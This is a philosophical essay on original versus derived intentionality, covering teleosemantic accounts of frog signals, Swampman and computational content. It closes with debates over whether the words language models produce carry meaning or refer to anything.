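Wittgenstein's picture of an old man on a steep path could show him climbing or sliding down, and a mental picture would be just as ambiguous. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) describe one person who pictures a plate of meatloaf while believing that dinner will be meatloaf, and another who has exactly the same image while thinking that soy loaf is a healthy alternative. The first person could also have had his belief while picturing his grandmother, who is famous for her meatloaf, or the rock singer Meat Loaf.

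Horgan and Tienson can reply that they mean the experience of understanding words or images in a particular way, not the images themselves, and that this experience leaves nothing further to interpret. Charles Siewert makes a similar claim about perception. When something looks X-shaped to you, he claims, your experience is accurate if there is an X-shaped thing there, and nobody has to add an interpretation to make this so.

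Siewert's claim is plausible. You and a friend could agree that seeing an X will mean "attack at dawn", just as the sailor's flags mean R, but the thing would still look X-shaped to you. The convention would give your experience a second meaning without replacing the first.

Thought is a harder case. If we identify an experience without mentioning its content, perhaps as the feeling of reading "68 + 57", the sceptic can ask why it is an experience of meaning addition and not quaddition. If we identify it as the experience of meaning addition, the question doesn't arise, but only because we have already said what the content is. Kripke thought of such experiences as raw feelings that need interpreting. His opponents think the experiences already have content, and they may be right. But their view is then close to Boghossian's, plus the claim that we can feel what we mean. It is also hard to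 believe that anyone could feel the difference between addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers too long to think about.

Bailey and Richards also object that Horgan and Tienson argue only that creatures with the same experiences must share certain contents, not that creatures with the same contents must have the same experiences. For all Horgan and Tienson have shown, someone who sees colours the other way round could represent the same things as you. So could a zombie, a creature that behaves like you but has no experiences. Bailey and Richards conclude that experience can't constitute content unless the two always vary together. Even then, they say, we need a further reason to think that experience determines content and not the reverse.

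Their demand that experience and content vary together is too strong. A ball can be coloured because it is red, even though another is coloured because it is blue. In the same way, two different experiences might each be enough for the same content. But the zombie example shows that although the argument from duplicates supports the claim that experience is enough for some content, it doesn't show that content requires experience.

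Bailey and Richards also point out that thoughts have parts that we can recombine, which is how a finite mind can think indefinitely many thoughts. Experiences don't seem to work like this. An image of a rabbit hopping over a fence isn't made from separate images of a rabbit, a fence and hopping. If each thought has its own simple feeling, we need an endless supply of feelings. If the feelings have parts that match the parts of thoughts, Bailey and Richards suspect that the feelings get this structure from the thoughts. Pitt acknowledges that his view must explain how the contents of thoughts combine and leaves the question for later work.

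### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green, though she isn't experiencing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the view, which treat her belief differently:

| Version | Claim | The sleeper's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All aboutness consists in conscious experience | It isn't a state that is about anything. She is only disposed to have thoughts about grass |
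| Moderate | Any aboutness that doesn't consist in experience depends at least partly on aboutness that does | It can be about grass because of its connection with conscious thoughts |
| Weak | Some aboutness consists in conscious experience | It may be about grass for reasons that have nothing to do with experience |

Pitt and Mendelovici defend the strong version. Strawson holds a similar view, which he illustrates with a dreamless sleeper called Louis. He imagines an instrument that can show either all of Louis's experiences or everything else in him. The first setting shows nothing, and the second shows only nerve cell activity. Strawson grants that Louis has thousands of beliefs, but he thinks that nothing in Louis is about anything until he wakes up or dreams. He also imagines a woman with a hard disk under her ribs that supplies atomic numbers whenever she wants them. The data on the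 disk aren't mental before surgeons connect it, and he doubts that connecting it while she sleeps would make them mental.

An opponent could say that the connection changes it, because the data can then guide what she thinks and does. Beliefs also seem to explain actions that involve no conscious thought, and it is hard to see how they could if they weren't about anything.

Most supporters therefore prefer the moderate version. Searle holds that an unconscious state is about something only if it is a disposition to have conscious states. Christopher Peacocke argues against accounts like this that dispositions to think are not enough for belief. Someone might sincerely have only egalitarian thoughts about women and still treat them as inferior, and we would naturally say he has sexist beliefs he is unaware of.

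David Bourget thinks standing beliefs depend on conscious thoughts, which may in turn get some of their content from other experiences. Uriah Kriegel instead suggests that a nonconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would be disposed to ascribe to it. This covers more cases, but it makes the content of most of our beliefs depend on interpretation, so the thinker's own experience, which was meant to be the source of meaning, supplies only a small part of it.

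### Conscious and unconscious machines

Strawson describes two robots that pick up blue cubes and drop them in a box. Engineers built and programmed Luke. Fluke is physically identical but came into existence by cosmic accident. Neither has any experience. Strawson accepts that their states are about cubes in a loose sense, in which a photograph is about what it shows. Unlike a written description of Mount Fuji, a photograph of the mountain doesn't have derived aboutness, since a camera that came into existence by accident would still take pictures of whatever was in front of it. But Strawson reserves the word "intentionality" for conscious states, and thinks that nothing means anything in a universe without experience, even if a fungus there happens to grow in the shape of the words of the Bill of Rights.

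Strawson's main argument is that if we credit an unconscious robot with real intentionality because of how it behaves, we have no good reason to deny it to a puddle that reflects a tree. Fodor told him in correspondence that a robot's thought that it's raining needn't differ from Fodor's own. A robot does seem to differ from a puddle in a relevant way, though. The robot Luke uses its states to find cubes, and can go wrong by picking up something else, whereas a puddle doesn't use its reflections for anything. Strawson would say that this is still only behaviour, but he needs more than the comparison with puddles to show that behaviour isn't enough for real intentionality.

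On the strong version of the view, no state of an unconscious machine is about anything, however useful its outputs are. The weak version leaves the question open. On the moderate version, the answer depends on how the other states get their content. If they have to be dispositions to have conscious thoughts, an unconscious machine has no such states. If their content comes from Kriegel's ideal interpreter, a machine's states could have content, but it would be derived. The encyclopedia also notes that supporters usually limit these claims to actual mental states, and can allow that other kinds of aboutness are possible.

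On Horgan and Tienson's account, any creature with the right experiences would have the beliefs that go with them, whatever it was made of. If a machine had those experiences, its users couldn't change its beliefs by relabeling its voltages. But not just any experience would do. Strawson considers a creature that looks after horses competently but experiences only colours unrelated to its behaviour. It is conscious, but it isn't thinking about horses, and he admits that he can't say exactly how much more experience it would need. Similarly, a machine whose only experience was a faint sensation of warmth could print sentences about Napoleon without thinking about him.

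Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness is an attempt to define the content of experience from within a system. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects among the system's parts. William Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Tononi argue that this structure is also what the experience means to the subject, whether awake or dreaming, and that a stimulus only triggers it. On this theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical organisation and not on its program, so an ordinary digital computer could simulate a brain and still have almost no experience. This account of meaning needs no interpreter, but "meaning" here is close to what an experience is like. The theory might explain why a visual scene seems spread out in space, but a structure inside a system doesn't by itself determine which object outside it a thought refers to.

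Strawson also accepts that experience alone can't determine what a thought is about. He describes two people who have exactly the same experience of thinking about a statue. One has seen a certain statue on Easter Island, or pictures of it, and is thinking about that statue. The other's experience comes from a freak event in the brain and isn't about any statue. Likewise, a conscious machine could have exactly the experience of someone thinking about Napoleon, but it would be thinking about him only if it had some connection with him, perhaps through what people had written.

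## Can meaning depend on context and still be original?

A thought that needs some connection with Napoleon in order to be about him doesn't have intrinsic intentionality in the strict sense. It could still have original intentionality, as long as the connection doesn't consist in someone reading it that way. The usual argument that something must have original intentionality is that borrowing has to stop somewhere:

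1. Some things mean something.
2. If a thing's meaning is derived, it comes from something else that already means something.
3. A series like this can't go back for ever or run in a circle.
4. So something has meaning that it didn't get from anything else's meaning.

The reason for the third premise is also the reason that thoughts can't all depend on interpreters. If every meaning were derived from another, there would be no original meaning to derive them from.

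One way to end the regress is to deny the first premise. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Walter Veit argues that we should take seriously the view that there is no content at all, and so no thoughts about things. But as Boghossian pointed out about a similar theory, it is hard to see how the denial could be true if it doesn't mean anything.

The third premise may also look doubtful, because thoughts and words might depend on each other for their meaning, as Donald Davidson held. A banknote's value works in a similar way. It is worth something because each shopkeeper expects other people to accept it, and nobody's acceptance has to come first. But this mutual dependence wouldn't make all meaning derived. *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015) defines derived intentionality as coming, at least in part, from other intentionality that exists independently. If neither thoughts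 nor words could have meaning without the other, neither is an independent source. The whole practice of thinking and talking would then have original meaning, even though no single thought or word would have it alone.

So the argument is good, but it proves less than people sometimes suppose. It doesn't establish what has original meaning, which might be a human thought, a signal in a frog's eye or the shared life of a community. It doesn't show that the meaning is intrinsic, since a state's meaning could depend on its surroundings without being derived from anything that already had meaning. It also doesn't show that only a conscious state could end the series.

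### From the vending machine to us

The response of Dennett's vending machine to a U.S. quarter is correct in the United States and an error in Panama, which looks like a plain case of derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland ask why the machine counts as a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that never makes a mistake. Some worthless slugs will always trigger the same response as quarters, by the same laws of physics. The engineers could fit a better sensor, but at some point it would cost more than the slugs do. Dennett answers that the machine is a quarter detector because its designers and owners want quarters. Giving it a memory of its years in the United States, such as a counter that keeps running in Panama, wouldn't obviously change what its state means there, because a machine ordered by the Panamanian government could be exactly like it inside.

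He thinks the same is true of animals, except that natural selection replaces the owners. As *Natural teleology and logic* explains, a frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. This is a mistake because frogs snap at things today as a result of snapping having brought in food in the past, not because of anything in the frog's nerves.

To extend the point to human beings, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You put yourself in a hibernation capsule and build a robot to carry it around, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. Since you can't foresee everything, the robot must be able to set goals and make plans by itself. Believers in original intentionality will say that the robot's states still have only derived meaning, because it exists to serve your purposes. But on the view of evolution that Dennett takes from Richard Dawkins,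 human beings are also robots of this kind, built to preserve their genes.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that our intentionality is "derived from the intentionality of natural selection, which is just as real". Dennett also calls our genes the "Unmeant Meaners" in "The Myth of Original Intentionality", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. If genes have meaning that nothing gave them, they have original intentionality, so it isn't a myth. If they don't literally mean anything, we can't have derived our meaning from them.

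Dennett could reply that he applies the same standard to genes, robots and people. On this view, we say that they mean things whenever this helps us predict what will happen, and there is no further fact about whether they do. But then he has no reason to call human intentionality derived. He also has to explain what makes a description helpful to the people who use it without assuming that their purposes are about anything.

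### Having a cause and borrowing a meaning

Nanay makes two objections to the step from natural selection to derived intentionality. The first comes from Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and one of them has a useful new trait. The other dies, and the survivor has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it through mutation and inheritance, and the death of the other offspring made no difference. If Sober is right, selection doesn't explain why any particular animal has the traits it has. But this objection is contested, and Nanay himself has argued against it elsewhere. Dennett could also rely on the weaker claim that selection explains why a trait is common in a population.

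Nanay's other objection is better. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it this morning, but nobody would say that its whiteness is derived. An external factor can help explain why a thing has a property without making that property derived.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, make a similar point about a diagram. By convention, the overlap between two circles can stand for what two classes have in common. Someone who reasons about classes may picture the circles instead of drawing them, and the philosopher Andy Clark suggests that this mental image also has its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa grant that nobody would have had such an image if the diagrams hadn't been invented. But thoughts about cars also depend on the invention of the car, and they don't have their content by convention.

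Some of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in the word "derived". Justin Fisher objects that long-term memories get their content from earlier perceptions, so even a memory of breakfast would have derived content. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, answers with an example from computing. Suppose we agree that a row of *n* strokes stands for the number *n*, and then run a program that adds one stroke to a row of four. In one sense, the program has derived a representation of five. But it hasn't set up a new convention, and only the original agreement counts as derivation in the sense that matters here. Similarly, the parts of the brain don't settle what a memory will mean by agreement. Aizawa admits that another of Fisher's examples, the concept of one thing being on another, needs more work. If you can't have that concept without first being able to represent things, its content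 seems to depend on other representations.

These replies show that a mind can have a cause outside itself without borrowing its meaning. They don't fully answer Dennett, because the vending machine's owners did more than cause its move to Panama. What they want from it also determines which of its responses are errors. Dennett thinks natural selection does this for our responses, and he may be right. But the owners want quarter-balboas, and wanting is already about something. Natural selection, in which some animals leave more offspring than others because of their inherited traits, isn't about anything, so a state that got its content from natural selection wouldn't have borrowed it.

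Dennett's two shopping lists, the one on paper and the one in the shopper's head, also differ. Adams and Aizawa point out that people need to be able to pick out a thing before they can agree what it will mean. A community could decide that a yellow flag means surrender, but nobody can decide that a certain pattern of firing neurons will mean milk, because we can find the pattern only by working out what the person is thinking.

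Clark replies with the case of Otto, a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook. The entries are in English, so their meaning is conventional, but Clark thinks they might also acquire a meaning that doesn't depend on convention, because they guide Otto as memories guide other people. Aizawa allows that this is possible in principle, but he would distrust any theory that gave ordinary notebooks content of their own. The entries' conventional meaning doesn't settle whether they also have the other kind, just as the meaning of a sailor's flags doesn't settle what she is thinking.

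### Functions that nobody intended

If some content isn't derived, something else must explain it, unless it is a basic fact. Menary (2010) complains that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of what fixes it, and Aizawa says that he doesn't need to endorse one. The best-known candidates are functional theories of content, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s. Applied to a frog, a theory like Millikan's works roughly as follows:

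1. Some ancestors of today's frogs had a mechanism in the eye and brain that sent a signal to the tongue when food flew past. They ate better than their rivals and left more offspring, which inherited the mechanism.
2. Frogs have the mechanism today because of what it did for their ancestors. Its function is therefore to help catch food, even in a frog that always misses.
3. The tongue can do its part only if there is food within reach when the signal arrives. So the signal has the content that there is food there.
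4. If the signal occurs when there is no food there, it misrepresents.

The third step concerns what the signal's user needs. That user is part of the same animal, so no outside observer has to read the signal.

In the fourth step, the mechanism fails to do what it is for, though none of its parts has to be broken. When a pellet flies past, the frog's eye works just as it does with a fly, and the frog is unlucky. The possibility of error is very important in these theories. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine isn't mistaken about anything. *How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2013) quotes Dretske's view that a system has "something approximating meaning" only if it can get things wrong.

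Dretske's own version gives learning a larger role. Suppose a pigeon's brain enters a certain state when a lamp is on, and the pigeon gets grain if it pecks at those times. Learning makes the state cause pecking because the state indicates that the lamp is on. From then on, the state has the function of indicating this, so it misrepresents if a reflection triggers it when the lamp is off. If learning can give states functions, perhaps training a machine can too.

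Nanay finds a problem in the second step. My heart is supposed to pump because earlier hearts did, so we need to explain what makes mine the same kind of thing as those. We can't say that it has the same function, since function is what we wanted to explain. We can't appeal to shape, because a fish's heart is built differently from a crocodile's and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent alone isn't enough, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because the same amphibian seems recent enough when we ask about the eagle's eyes. Nanay concludes that how far back to go depends on what selection favoured the trait for, and that the explanation is therefore circular.

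I don't think it has to be. We can follow a line of copies back for as long as selection kept favouring them for the same effect. To do that, we need to know what earlier forelimbs did and how that affected survival, but we don't have to assume that the eagle's wing has a function.

Dennett agrees with Millikan about what the machine in Panama would mean, and he counts her as an ally against original intentionality. But in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan asks why two people who both take natural selection seriously should disagree about meaning. Part of her answer is that Dennett thinks we have to interpret nature's purposes much as we interpret a person's, which always leaves some freedom in the interpretation. On a functional theory, what hearts are for depends on which of their effects kept hearts in existence, and that was true before anyone interpreted anything. If "original"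 just means that the meaning isn't borrowed, Millikan has a theory of original intentionality.

### Fly, food or small dark thing?

In 1959 Jerry Lettvin and his colleagues reported recordings from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. Many fibres were highly selective for things that matter to a frog. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, quotes their remark that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if the food doesn't move.

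So what is the frog's signal about? Egan lists several candidates, and they give different verdicts on the same snap of the tongue:

| Possible content of the signal | An ordinary fly passes | A lead pellet passes | A poisonous fly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is food | True | False | False |
| There is a fly | True | False | True |
| There is a small dark moving thing | True | True | True |
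| There is a fly or a pellet | True | True | True |

The last row illustrates Fodor's disjunction problem, which also arose for the network that responds to dogs and to badly lit horses. If a signal is about whatever sets it off, it can never be wrong. The vending machine's owners can settle what its signals are about, but a frog has no owner to do this. Functional theories can rule out the last row because pellets never helped any frog to survive.

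Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't distinguish between snapping at flies, at food and at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were nearly always flies, and flies were nearly always food, so selection that favoured snapping at one also favoured snapping at the others.

Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" answers part of this. A toy sieve lets through only the smallest balls, which happen to be green. It selects green balls, but for being small, since they would still fall through if someone painted them red. Similarly, frogs did well because what they swallowed fed them. Its being dark didn't help them, and its being a fly helped only because flies are nourishing. This favours "food" as the content, which is close to Millikan's answer.

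But size, darkness and movement explain why the frog's eye responded, and the eye can't detect nourishment. Karen Neander therefore holds that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Each theory gives a definite answer, but they base their answers on different parts of the frog's history.

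Perhaps nothing settles which of them is right about the frog. A frog can't suspect that something small and dark isn't food, or examine it more closely to find out. A person who bites into a wax apple can do both, so we have reason to credit her with separate thoughts about how it looks and whether it is edible. More complicated minds can rule out more of the rival contents in this way, but not all of them, because a history of success with rabbits or sums fits Quine's and Kripke's odd alternatives just as well.

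Philosophers still disagree about how damaging this is. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero Piccinini recalls meeting three philosophers from Rutgers who were sure that the attempt to explain content in natural terms had failed completely, though they couldn't explain offhand why. The first person to reply sympathized with them, on the grounds that no natural relation gives a state a single definite content.

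Even if that is right, it doesn't make the frog's signal derived, because indefinite content can still be original. It may be indefinite whether the signal is about flies or small dark things, but it isn't about the weather, and that doesn't depend on anyone's convention.

### A man without a past

If content comes from history, something without a history should have no content. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact double of a living man. Swampman walks out, talks and waves away flies as the man would, but evolution and learning have played no part in making him. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, sets out the argument that many functional theorists accept:

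1. Nothing has content unless some standard makes it correct or incorrect.
2. Nothing sets any standards for a creature without a past.
3. So Swampman's states have no content.

To illustrate the second premise, Lalor imagines having a heart attack just as such a double of him appears. The double clutches its chest too. But Lalor's heart is failing to perform its function, whereas the thing in the double's chest has no function. We might call it faulty because it resembles a human heart, but it might count as healthy if we compared it with Klingon organs.

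Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman isn't thinking anything. Millikan and David Papineau reply that they are trying to discover what content is, as chemists discovered what water is, and that intuitions about an impossible-sounding case are poor evidence. Lalor adds that it is usually safe to assume that whatever walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, but only because accidental ducks are so improbable. He also suggests that we would be less confident that Swampman thinks if he appeared on a planet with no oxygen, no people and light too chaotic to see by.

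Lalor's own view is a compromise. Suppose he is about to wave away a fly when the lightning strikes, so that Swampman's hand goes up too. Swampman will keep waving only if there is a fly near him. Once a real fly keeps him waving, Lalor thinks, his states are about that fly. If something moved him from planet to planet, each with its own insects that look like flies, too quickly for him to finish looking at one, his states would be about nothing.

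Lalor's answer gives Swampman some thoughts within a second or two. It won't satisfy people who think he could begin life thinking that seven is prime. It also relies on very little contact with the world to explain what the usual theory explains by millions of years of selection. I suspect that anyone who accepts it has already moved some way towards explaining content by what a creature can do now.

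Two other proposals emphasise present activity. The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch argues that cells such as neurons have a minimal aboutness because they rearrange their own structure in response to damage, nutrients and other conditions, which existing computer components don't do. The physicist Jochen Szangolies proposes symbols that read themselves and so need no separate reader, modelled on John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself from a description it contains. But something still has to make a cell's response about one feature of its environment rather than another, and a symbol that reads itself still needs a connection to anything else it is about.

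The Swampman case is a problem for functional theories, but it doesn't support the view that meaning needs an interpreter. If Swampman has no thoughts when he climbs out of the swamp, a passer-by can't give him any by treating his noises as English.

### Do scientists supply the content?

Egan again gives interpreters a role, but this time they are scientists, who assign contents to signals like the frog's to help explain what an animal can do. She therefore calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the one correct content of the frog's signal.

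Egan distinguishes two kinds of content in computational theories of the mind. David Marr's theory of vision describes a filter that takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and calculates how quickly it changes from place to place. The filter's states have mathematical content because they stand for the calculation's inputs and outputs. The same filter would perform the same calculation in an ear. A theorist who wants to explain sight also describes the states as representing light and the edges of objects, which Egan calls cognitive content.

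In one of her examples, a mechanism called Visua has states that correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows. Each mechanism helps its owner see what is where. A textbook for use on Earth describes Visua as representing edges. Then an editor who wants to sell the book on both planets gets the author to describe both mechanisms as representing "edgedows", which include edges and shadows. Sales on Earth collapse, because readers there wanted to know how they see edges.

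Egan concludes that cognitive content belongs to an "intentional gloss" on the theory and not to the theory itself. Error is also relative to what we want to explain. If a shadow in dim light triggers Visua, we say it mistook the shadow for an edge, even though it did its calculation correctly.

Other philosophers think content plays a larger role than this. According to *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't identify the physical vehicles without first assigning them a content, because neuroscientists look for activity that accompanies a particular stimulus or action. Egan agrees that they have to look for activity of this kind. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, also defends the role of content in explanation, against the suggestion that content comes only from scientists' interpretations.

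Mace and Roskies's argument isn't decisive, since a state can correlate with a stimulus without representing it. But Egan's example doesn't show that scientists create the content either. The textbook's author can choose between "edge" and "edgedow" because both are accurate. Even if nobody had written the textbook, Visua would correlate with edges on Earth, and the animal would use it to find its way around. Egan herself says that a state has its cognitive content only because the device uses the state in certain ways. Scientists choose which of these facts to mention according to their purposes, much as they choose in how much detail to describe a circuit.

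Egan's account also can't apply to every thought, and she doesn't claim that it does, because of the regress. Choosing a description to suit readers on Earth already requires thoughts about readers and about Earth. She treats the intentionality of people's mental states as something cognitive science still has to explain, and says that explaining it by assuming more intentionality would be a failure.

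### Is a function enough?

A heart has a function and can fail to perform it, but a heartbeat isn't about blood. So having a function isn't enough to have content. Functional theorists answer that the frog's signal differs from a heartbeat because it guides the tongue towards something outside the frog, guidance that normally succeeds only when a certain condition holds there.

Some philosophers think this is still not content. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, distinguishes being directed at something from representing it as being a certain way, and discusses Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's view that biology can supply only the first. On this view, the frog aims at the fly without representing it as food, as a fly or as anything else, so none of the rows in the table is right. Steiner thinks content appears only with language and the social practices that go with it.

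That would make human thought depend on other people, which is a harder case than the frog. What Burge's patient thinks about arthritis depends partly on what doctors mean by the word, which doesn't depend on him. If intentionality is derived whenever even part of it comes from someone else's, his thought is partly derived. But he differs from the vending machine because the doctors' usage affects his thought only through his intention to talk about the same disease as they do, whereas the machine has no view about which coins its owners want. The doctors must also have got their meaning from somewhere, so the regress argument applies to the community as a whole even if it doesn't apply to him alone.

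Meaning that depends on context is derived only if the context includes something that already has meaning and can pass it on, such as a drinks company in Panama. A pond full of flies includes nothing like that. If Millikan is even roughly right, the pond and the frog's ancestry are still enough to give the frog's signal a meaning of its own, though perhaps not a very exact one. If Steiner is right, original meaning requires a community of speakers, but they don't need anyone outside the community to interpret them.

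## Do the words that language models write refer to anything?

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training mostly on text that people wrote. Suppose someone asks one about the history of logic and it replies, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, so the reply is false if "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But does "Peano" in the model's reply refer to him, or to anyone?

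Horst's distinctions between kinds of meaning apply here too. The sentence obviously means something to its readers. It is less clear whether it means something in English, so that it would be false even if nobody read it, or whether the model means anything by it. These last two questions can have different answers. A tourist who repeats a phrase she doesn't understand can say something rude in Hungarian without meaning anything rude. Most of the recent dispute is about meaning in a public language such as English. Settling it wouldn't show that a machine has original intentionality, because public words have derived meaning even when a person writes them.

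### The argument that the text is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So what language models write has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to interpret it the other way.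 Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect the string with the conventions of English. Sita has the kind of intention they require if she says "bat" because of a thought that contains her concept of the animal, even if she isn't consciously thinking about conventions.

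Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models process text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, frequent strings of characters that are often shorter than a word, and gives each token a number. They point out that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they think nothing inside it distinguishes these from language. They add that "bat" always gets the same encoding, so a model couldn't intend one kind of bat rather than the other.

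That last claim is true only of the first stage of processing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) explains that the networks behind current chatbots then adjust the encoding of each word to fit its context. "Racket" near "tennis" and "serve" gets a different encoding from "racket" near "din" and "banging", and there is strong evidence that models distinguish the senses of words in this way. This shows that something in a model can select one of two words with the same spelling, though it doesn't show that models have intentions.

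Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. Suppose someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. She has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use that word. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a speaker's mind selects, often unconsciously, has its usual meaning whatever the speaker intended.

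This is compatible with what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about Sita, whose thought selected the word for the animal. But the woman who said "rats" was still trying to speak English, and the doctor was writing to somebody. These cases show that a word can have its usual meaning without a specific intention behind it, but not that it could have that meaning if its producer had no intentions at all, as may be true of a language model. If a model has none, something else would have to connect its words with English.

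### Joining the chain behind a name

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) think that the history of the words could make a language model's words refer. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Like Putnam's ant, a group of ants that traced the same sentence by chance wouldn't have said anything.

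Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Kripke argued that names generally work like this. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on, and eventually strangers can refer to him without being able to say who he is.

A language model could have learned the name from the same sentence Luke read. A common objection is that models receive only form, the arrangement of marks, and that form doesn't settle what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree, but reply that the marks also have a history, which can settle reference even if the model has no access to that history. Luke has no access to it either, since he thinks the name goes back to the man who proved the theorem.

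They think that whether a model can use a name to refer then depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. They think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, but don't claim to have proved that it belongs. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy can refer to Peano, but most would also assume that he wants to get out. So the story shows that isolation needn't prevent reference, but it doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could refer.

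Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models don't meet Kripke's condition for borrowing a name, which is that the borrower must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be slight enough for a child to have, and they leave open whether a model could have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even a slight intention must distinguish the emperor from the aardvark, and that models have no such intention.

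The philosopher Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design can replace the intention. A name keeps referring to the same person or thing because people intend to use it as others did, whereas training makes a model use words as its training texts did. I think this is the right way to read the aardvark example. Something has to connect a new use of "Napoleon" with earlier ones, and in people it is usually an intention. A model that talks about Waterloo in one conversation and about an aardvark's bath in another, depending on what the user has said, keeps the two uses apart by some other means.

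Another defence of the text's meaning appeals to conceptual role, the part a word plays in reasoning. This role may be what gives "and" its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models can capture such roles without contact with the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND gate has the same pattern as "and", and that something with this pattern means "and" only if it joins statements. They conclude that a model's "and" doesn't mean anything, because its sentences don't state anything.

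They are right that the pattern isn't enough, but the last step assumes that the sentences are meaningless. If the names in them refer to things because of the names' history, the sentences may well state something, and "and" could then get its meaning from its role.

### A theory that isn't only about people

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also start from externalism but think its usual versions are too closely tied to human beings. In their main example, a bank's computer system called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and she is refused a mortgage. She asks what makes "550" a statement about her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network with about 150,000 connections, but nothing in it answers her question.

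Cappelen and Dever say that she is looking in the wrong place, like someone who studies the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is worth a dollar. The answer lies partly in the system's history. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different data, the same network might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

Externalist theories usually mention human evolution, human ways of learning a language or human intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove whatever is peculiar to people and keep the more general pattern. They suggest that a system can use a name to denote the object that is the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then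 a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training. A better rule would also include the conversation, in which the customer is the source of the information.

There are many ways to generalise a theory about people, and Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing the one that gives us as interpreters the most knowledge. On their view, an individual reader still can't decide what "Peano" means, but our interests help to determine which theory of meaning is correct for machines. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show the problem with this using an imaginary frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather by treating the croak as a word, even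 though it isn't one.

### Why readers learn from it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain how people learn from meaningless text. They say readers in effect pretend that a competent English speaker wrote it, which gives it what they call ersatz meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, she will assume that "bat" stands for the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. She learns that bats can fly, although on their view there was no fact about what "bat" meant in the model's answer.

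This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the text is so often true under that interpretation. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen, all of them real, and his children enrolled in one. Nobody could find a camp by reading ants' trails. The explanation must involve some connection between the camps and the names on the list, and externalists think that reference depends on such connections.

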